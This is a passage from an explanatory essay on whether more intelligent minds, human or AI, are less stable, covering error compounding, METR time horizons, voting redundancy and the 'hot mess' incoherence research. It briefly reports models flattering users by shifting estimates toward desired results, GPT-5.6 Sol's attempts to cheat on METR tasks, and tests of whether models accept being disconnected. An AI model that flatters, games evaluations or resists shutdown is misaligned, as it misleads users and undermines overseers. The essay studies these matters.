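The pattern was weaker between brothers but still present for most disorders, so family background can't fully explain it. Other possible explanations are that more intelligent men are less inclined to see a doctor, or that mental illness in adolescence lowered some men's test scores. In Sweden, Brown, Abrahamsson and colleagues (2025) found higher rates of psychiatric disorders in people with intellectual disabilities (*Elevated psychiatric and substance use disorders in people with intellectual disabilities*).

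Bipolar disorder may be an exception. It is the condition most like instability, since moods swing between mania and depression. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies, from New Zealand and Sweden, in which people of high ability were more likely to develop bipolar disorder but less likely to develop other disorders. According to the review, these results should be treated with caution because neither study was designed to examine gifted young people. In the Norwegian data, the diagnosis closest to bipolar disorder was only weakly linked to ability, and the most able men showed no clear increase in risk.

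A broader version of the belief is that intelligence stops helping, or starts to do harm, above some threshold. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* tested this using four American and British studies that followed a total of 48,558 people over many years. It found no practically important threshold that appeared consistently across the studies, whether for education, work, health or social life.

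All of this evidence comes from humans, so it can't show that a far more intelligent mind would be stable. But more intelligent people generally have fewer mental disorders, which removes one of the main reasons for expecting instability.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the puzzle about evolution into a test for proposed improvements to human beings, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would really be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved that way? They describe three kinds of good answer, and advise caution when there isn't one, because the change may have a hidden drawback.

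The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. People evolved as hunter-gatherers, when food was often scarce. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits, so somewhat greater brain growth, which might once have been harmful, might now be useful. Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

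Another possible answer is that people want something different from what evolution favoured. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a later version of the work, gives the example of a drug that increases compassion. A very compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later came back to attack, which would have lowered that person's chances of leaving descendants, but the same trait could still be good for society. Adapting something to a new goal can also take less skill than designing it did. A mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW could easily turn one into a container for collecting rain.

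The remaining answer is that evolution could not reach the improvement. It probably couldn't have produced silicon chips, however useful they might have been to a brain. It can also get stuck when every small step reduces fitness. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this may be why people still have an appendix. Losing it might help, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected. Evolution is also slow. A recessive mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them.

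Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the challenge assumes evolution produces the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution only makes their test stricter, so a proposal that passes is more likely to be safe. This is a good defence of the test as a guide for medicine, but it doesn't support using the same reasoning to predict that a superhuman mind must be unstable, because overestimating evolution would then make a false prediction look well founded.

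### Applying the challenge to artificial minds

Hills and Hertwig exclude information technology from their argument because cultures pass it on, whereas natural selection shapes human abilities such as attention and memory. Someone could still ask why evolution never produced a superhuman mind if such a mind could be stable. All three of Bostrom and Sandberg's answers to that question can be given for a machine, though each leaves some reason for caution.

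Built minds face different physical trade-offs from evolved ones. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, a research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, says that connecting ten times as many chips to an AI is easier than widening the human birth canal. Machines also have no calorie budget. But developers have limited computing power, data and training time. Training a model on one skill uses time that could have gone to another, and a company that answers millions of requests a day can't have its model check every answer at length.

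At any moment, these limits can force the same kind of trade-off that a body faces. But developers can enlarge the budget within months, as in the example with 140 units. How they use the increase determines whether reliability improves.

The warning about sleep also applies to AI. An engineer who doesn't know why a system has some feature should be careful about removing it. Engineers often change training without knowing everything the change will affect. The instruction training in Zhou and colleagues' study may be an example, since it increased wrong answers as well as correct ones.

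Developers keep the AI designs that do well on their tests and sell well, which aren't necessarily the most dependable ones. If dependability has had little influence on that choice, there may be easy ways to improve it, just as there may be easy ways to increase compassion in humans. But selecting for something other than what people want can also produce systems with unwanted aims, and MIRI expects this to happen with superhuman AI.

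Training shares some of evolution's weaknesses. It improves a model through many small adjustments, and MIRI argues that, although it is much less random than natural selection, it also finds simple workable solutions first and then builds on them. A training run can therefore settle on a design that no small change would improve. But engineers, unlike evolution, can then start again with a different design, add a separate program to check the model's work, or return to an earlier version if the new one is worse.

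The premise about balance does not carry over to AI. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to adjust the human mind, yet Bostrom and colleagues find many places where it fell short, partly because migration and changes in climate kept altering the conditions. Developers have had only a few years with large language models, and they have kept changing their methods. There is no evidence that current AI designs are at the best balance between capability and reliability, and without that premise, it does not follow mathematically that a gain in one must cause a larger loss in the other.

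There is some evidence that AI models have not all reached the point where becoming more robust means becoming less capable. In the September 2026 study of agents in simulated apps, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well in clean environments, but Astra was far more robust in misleading ones. If both models had reached that point, so wide a gap would be hard to explain. Part of the gap could still be a real trade-off, because Flash may have advantages that the study didn't measure, such as speed or price.

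This could change if companies compete for decades with similar methods and budgets. They may use up the easy improvements, and further gains in capability could then start to reduce reliability. Some limits don't depend on evolution, since mathematicians have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in certain artificial problems. Showing that greater intelligence must make every mind less stable would require a similar proof about minds in general, and the history of the human brain doesn't provide one.

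## How errors build up over long tasks and how redundancy reduces them

Errors compound over long tasks, which is a reason to expect capability and reliability to rise together. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time.

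Turning the formula round gives the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps:

| Steps the model gets right | Task length at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

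*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a single-step test but makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long.

This is the strongest argument that capability and reliability rise together. It holds even though capability requires only occasional success, because a model that completes a 100-step task on one attempt in five must still get 98.4% of the steps right. A system whose steps often fail can't do very long tasks unless something catches the failures, and a system that catches its own failures is also more reliable.

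But the argument covers only the reliability of individual steps. A model whose per-step reliability improves from 99% to 99.9% will succeed on 93% of its old 69-step tasks, but it will still fail half the time if its users move on to 693-step tasks.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, instead of by the number of steps. It records or estimates this time for each task, and most of the tasks involve software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

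*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human, however much it has already done. This constant chance, which statisticians call the hazard rate, gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

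The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. METR also found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. By this measure, reliability at a fixed task length was improving along with capability.

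Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fits Ord's constant-hazard model badly. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, whereas Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore did surprisingly well on long tasks for a model that failed so many short ones, although estimates for any single model are noisy.

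Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, that sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the figure for Opus 4.5 but still above it. Ord had expected an unusually low k for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was ordinary.

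Hamilton's k changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, so their success rates rose on both short and long tasks.

### What a short 80% horizon suggests

A falling hazard rate would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has gone without failing. But the same curve can appear even if no agent behaves this way, because tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

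An invented example comes close to the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task. Its half-life is 18 hours on the first kind, which makes up 60% of tasks, and 30 minutes on the second, which makes up the other 40%. The hazard is constant within each kind.

| Length of task | Success on the easier kind | Success on the harder kind | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
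| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, even though nothing about the agent changes during a task. It is good at one kind of work and bad at another, rather than erratic. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart could give it tasks of nearly six hours of the kind it does well and still expect 80% success.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that we cannot determine from METR's curves which of these explanations is correct. If the 80% horizon on a curve of the type METR fits is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards could have produced the curve. Tasks on which the hazard rises could also have produced it.

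According to work that Zhao cites, when a model attempted the same METR task repeatedly, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Success therefore depends heavily on which task the model faces, and less on chance than the short 80% horizons suggest.

Repeated attempts can also test whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a 30-minute task equals the chance of succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. Requiring two successes instead of one would therefore halve the 50% horizon, and requiring four would cut it to a quarter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao discusses, requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao's own tests found no sign of a falling hazard. In METR's older data,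 the results for all five of the most capable models suggested a rising hazard.

That finding is fragile. In METR's newer data, Zhao's main analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them when it included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method assumes that attempts are independent and that a long task is like a short one that goes on longer. If difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time, the hazard will also seem to rise. Zhao is the sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting.

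Data from inside OpenAI also suggest a mixture of tasks with different hazards. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the hazard were constant and equal for all tasks, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21% rather than 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, and agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring model training but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so its figures do not depend only on how good the models are.

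Horizons at very high reliability are especially hard to estimate because the data don't show which curve is right. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about 16 seconds. METR's usual curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

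Newer measurements have not resolved the matter. METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the whole approach is too optimistic. He points out that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He suggests this is partly because tasks a computer can score are tidier than real work.

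### When one mistake makes the next more likely

The formula pⁿ assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the error rate at the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

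All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors the models made. The researchers checked each addition against the model's own previous total, so an old mistake carried forward did not count as a new one.

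The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models were no less prone to it.

Reasoning in text before answering did remove the effect in this test. Versions of Qwen3 that reason this way were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that either reinforcement learning, which rewards success, had made these models less likely to continue the pattern, or the models work out each turn afresh. Hiding older turns also helped ordinary models, but this suits only tasks in which those turns no longer matter. Asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

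GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed agents by hand and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In these messier, more realistic tasks, it is often unclear which step was wrong.

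A mistake can also lead to a wrong answer without making new mistakes more likely, if the model builds on it. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) asked models to track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and write down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one arrangement in a model's notes with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the answer that followed from the wrong arrangement in 16% to 18% of cases, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so in 97% to 100%. No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases.

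Small models often fail to follow the false step because they can't follow any steps, so the fact that larger models follow it more often doesn't by itself show that they are more fragile. When Xin left the notes alone, the main 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right on 99.7% of problems with 24 swaps, and the 0.6-billion-parameter one on 2.7%. The larger model carries errors forward for the same reason that it carries correct results forward, and it makes far fewer errors of its own. But even among problems that the models had tracked correctly before the change, larger models followed the false step more often, so their skill does not explain the whole difference.

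Xin switched off the extra reasoning that had removed self-conditioning in the other study. A study that Xin cites found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when researchers put errors into their mathematical working. In mathematics, a model may have other ways to notice that a step is wrong.

### Whether larger models deteriorate faster

Chakrabarti (2026) goes further and claims in a preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, that bigger language models are less reliable. The study measures how often models make unsupported factual claims at the start and end of long answers. On the LongFact++ benchmark, the error rate of every Qwen3 model rose during an answer. The end rates below are calculated from each model's starting rate and the relative rise Chakrabarti reports.

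| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

Chakrabarti emphasises that, over the course of an answer, the smallest model's error rate rose by 14% of its starting value and the largest model's by 153%. But the smallest model's error rate started at 63%, so it could rise by at most 59% of that value before reaching 100%. In percentage points, the 4B model's error rate rose most. The largest model still made far fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest made at the start.

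Some of the effect remains after allowing for the models' different starting points. The odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) rose about 1.5-fold in the smallest model and 3.1-fold in the largest. The largest model also did less well on two other benchmarks. On one built from topics in real conversations with chatbots, its error rate reached about 85% by the end of an answer, compared with 92% for the smallest model and 70% for the 14B model. The margins of error are wide, but a larger model's advantage can clearly shrink a great deal over a long answer.

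False claims also tended to follow one another, especially in larger models. In the 0.6B model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the 8B model was less likely to make a false claim in either case. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the 0.6B model. After a false claim, the rates were about 50% and 80%.

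Chakrabarti, who works alone, tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading companies' much larger models. Answers may also begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which would raise the error rate even if no mistake caused another. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer word choices at risky moments, which cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. If that holds up, much of the deterioration comes from how models choose words and is not an unavoidable result of size.

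### Voting among unreliable parts

Long before language models existed, engineers had to deal with errors that build up. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Several copies of a part do the same job, and the machine uses the output that most of them give. This works even if the parts that pick the majority output sometimes fail, as long as every part fails rarely enough and the failures are independent.

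Suppose three voters are each right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

The timing of the vote also matters. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If three copies each attempt the whole task and then vote, at least two will be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. If the three copies vote at every step instead, each step is right 99.97% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time.

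*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail with more than five or six disks.

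The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the request until one reply had three more votes than any other, then went on to the next move.

If a reply is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of k votes picks the right reply with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 99.9%, this gives:

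| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system completed the game without error. The extra computation is modest, because the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the computation rises exponentially with the number of steps in each request, since long replies rarely match exactly.

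GPT-4.1 mini was far from the most capable model available in 2025. In early tests, small models without special reasoning training made errors about as often as more advanced models and cost less. A system can therefore become much more reliable without a more intelligent model, which is evidence against the idea that reliability and capability must either move together or conflict. The system became more reliable at carrying out instructions, but it didn't gain the ability to solve problems that the model could not already solve, since Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They have begun to test versions in which models divide the task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

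### How shared errors limit voting

Voting reduces errors that vary between attempts, which are the part of a model's error that error-incoherence measures. It can't remove an error that every voter makes. If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, the majority will still be wrong at least 5% of the time.

| Number of voters | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if half the errors are shared |
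|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 95.0% |

However many voters join, accuracy cannot exceed 95%.

Shared errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues first tried the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full game, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if the errors had been independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They could not see why certain positions were difficult. Replies that were very long or in the wrong format were often signs of confusion, so the system discarded them, which reduced shared errors. Rewording the request between votes might reduce them further.

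Voting helped Sinha and colleagues much less. Taking a majority vote at each turn of their adding task improved results only marginally, far less than reasoning before answering did. One likely reason is that all their voters saw the same conversation, including the same earlier mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each voter a fresh and very short request. A majority vote also can't help when the voters are usually wrong, as models that did not reason first were in a harder version with two additions per turn.

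Even models from different companies can share errors. In Allen and Peterson's hospital study, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all moved their estimates towards the result the user wanted. A vote among them would have confirmed the mistake, and their agreement could have made it more convincing. These companies train their models on similar text and reward them for pleasing users, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

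Checking does not have this weakness if the check is sound. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 30% of attempts. A majority of five attempts would be correct only 16% of the time. But if a thorough set of tests can recognise a correct program, one success is enough, and the chance of at least one in five attempts is 83%. Such tests also catch errors that the attempts share, because the tests are independent of the model. If all five programs fail, the user learns that none of them works.

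Redundancy therefore works best on steps that someone can check and undo. A programmer, for example, can discard a faulty draft and ask for another. Open-ended work such as a business plan is harder to vote on, because good plans won't match word for word. Bad plans may also agree because they share a flaw. Actions such as sending an e-mail or making a payment are harder still, because the vote has to come before anyone can see the consequences. A company needs other safeguards for these actions, such as a spending limit or a person who approves each payment.

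## Whether errors become more random as reasoning gets longer

How much voting can help depends on a model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that varies between attempts. Some researchers expect that share to grow as AI becomes more intelligent. The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, which proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

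Sohl-Dickstein used "coherent behaviour" to mean behaviour that serves one consistent set of goals. Many warnings about superhuman AI assume that it would pursue a single goal relentlessly, and so would do great harm if that goal were even slightly wrong. He doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet constantly undermine their own plans.

### How people ranked intelligence and coherence

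He tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis.

The entities one group considered more intelligent were generally those the other group considered less coherent. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models. People also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the difference, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce.

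He concluded that a superhuman AI would probably fail in inconsistent ways rather than pursue one wrong goal with superhuman skill. He thought people would notice these failures at every stage of development.

The survey is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and he called it a pilot study. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had several parts. They had to judge how well a single fixed aim explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are and how much it undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a later critique, pointed out that these are different qualities. A university that teaches students, treats patients and runs sports teams has no single aim, but it may do all three well without undermining itself.

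People may also mistake a plan they don't understand for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein gives the example of crows, which might be as coherent as sea anemones even though we understand fewer of their actions. He also accepts that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the fraction the agent applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them has 8 useful units, while an agent with 100 units that applies only 30% has 30.

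### Measuring bias and variance

A survey of opinions can't show how AI models actually fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this directly. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has only bias. Variance is how widely the model's results scatter around their average, and it is the only source of error in a scale whose readings vary but are right on average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if every error is the same and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

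Two invented models show why this number needs care:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Model B has a quarter of model A's error, and its results vary less. Its error-incoherence is still higher because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

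For a test that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the model's pass rate. If the model passes on a share p of its attempts, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to the failure rate, 1 − p, and dividing the variance by the failure rate gives p. Over a whole set of tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried the same test again.

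### Longer reasoning and less repeatable mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers advanced science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, which checks each repair with automatic tests, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

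Each model attempted each task about 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the instructions, with three attempts per set. The variance on those benchmarks therefore reflects sensitivity to the instructions as well as inconsistency.

When the researchers grouped questions by how long models reasoned about them, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It also rose with the number of actions agents took in SWE-bench. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. The evidence from the safety questions is less complete, because the researchers left out sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend.

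Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and more random errors. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two groups had similar success rates.

More mistakes don't automatically mean higher error-incoherence, although some readers argued that the link with difficulty was trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks. Suppose a model always passes nine of ten short tests and always fails the tenth. Its error-incoherence is 0, because retrying never helps. If it passes each of ten long tests on 60% of attempts, its error-incoherence is 0.6, but this falls to 0.2 if it passes each on only 20% of attempts. A rise on longer coding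 tasks therefore means more of the failures were on tests the model sometimes passed, as we would expect if small errors build up by chance over a long task.

Even when long and short attempts at the same question are compared, there is another possible explanation, which is that a long argument may make more of the wrong answers look plausible. Suppose short attempts give the right answer 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. Long attempts are right just as often but split their errors equally among B, C and D. Error-incoherence, calculated from squared errors, then rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The cause might be how the question is built rather than a tendency of models to lose track.

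This explanation doesn't apply directly to the coding results, since each software test has only two outcomes. However, an agent that takes more actions may change more of the program, and so risk breaking more of the parts that work. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

Reasoning for longer doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length caused random errors, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. An unusually long attempt more likely means that the model is having trouble. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help by giving models more room to correct mistakes. They looked for evidence of this by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but found no clear relationship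 with error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence.

Combining several attempts had a much clearer benefit. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to each choice, using up to 32 answers at a time. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging three of model B's attempts would cut its variance from 0.015 to 0.005, its total error from 0.02 to 0.01, and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. When error-incoherence is high, repeating a task and averaging the answers can therefore remove much of the error.

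### Whether larger models fail less consistently

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models did better on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers emphasised the increases in error-incoherence when most of the evidence pointed to decreases. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the other. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and say that bias and variance both fall as models get larger. By that account, larger models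 are less erratic in absolute terms, even where variance makes up a larger share of their remaining error.

Ordinary improvement could produce the whole pattern. The table shows the error-incoherence for a single question when a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The last column uses the logarithmic version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues mainly use for multiple-choice questions. It assumes that the model answers with a single letter, as the Qwen3 models did.

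| Right answer | Wrong answer | From squared errors | From logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A model that improves from 20% to 95% accuracy on a hard question ends up with higher error-incoherence, even though it is now almost always right. In the logarithmic version of the measure, nearly all of the error counts as variance once the right answer becomes the most common one.

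Easy questions can show the opposite trend for the same reason. Suppose a small model gets nine easy questions right 80% of the time and always gets a tenth wrong. A larger model gets the nine right 98% of the time but also always misses the tenth. Its error-incoherence, calculated from squared errors, falls from 0.51 to 0.15, because the tenth question now causes most of the error. The answer key for the tenth question might even be wrong, which would count as bias because the researchers assumed every key was correct.

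Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the raw data from these experiments and found that larger models were more consistent, not less, by most conventional measures. The claim that more capable models behave more randomly therefore depends heavily on dividing variance by a shrinking total error.

### Small models that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether a model first learns what to aim at or how to get there reliably. They used an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), is shaped like a bowl in four dimensions, with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the path to the bottom was harder to follow.

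The optimiser moved downhill in steps of fixed length 0.005. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its runs, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the optimiser's next step, written as a string of digits. After training, each network made 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so any mistake affected the steps that followed.

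Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. Smaller networks eventually strayed from the path and stalled, which limited their variance. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this reading, arguing that a small network's bias comes from a lack of skill rather than a different aim, much as a current can carry a weak swimmer somewhere they weren't trying to go. If the small networks never had a wrong objective, the falling bias in larger ones shows growing skill and is little evidence of how an AI acquires its goals.

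The experiment is also a poor guide to erratic behaviour because the networks produced every digit without randomness. A network would always follow the same path from a given starting point, so the variance must come from differences between starting points.

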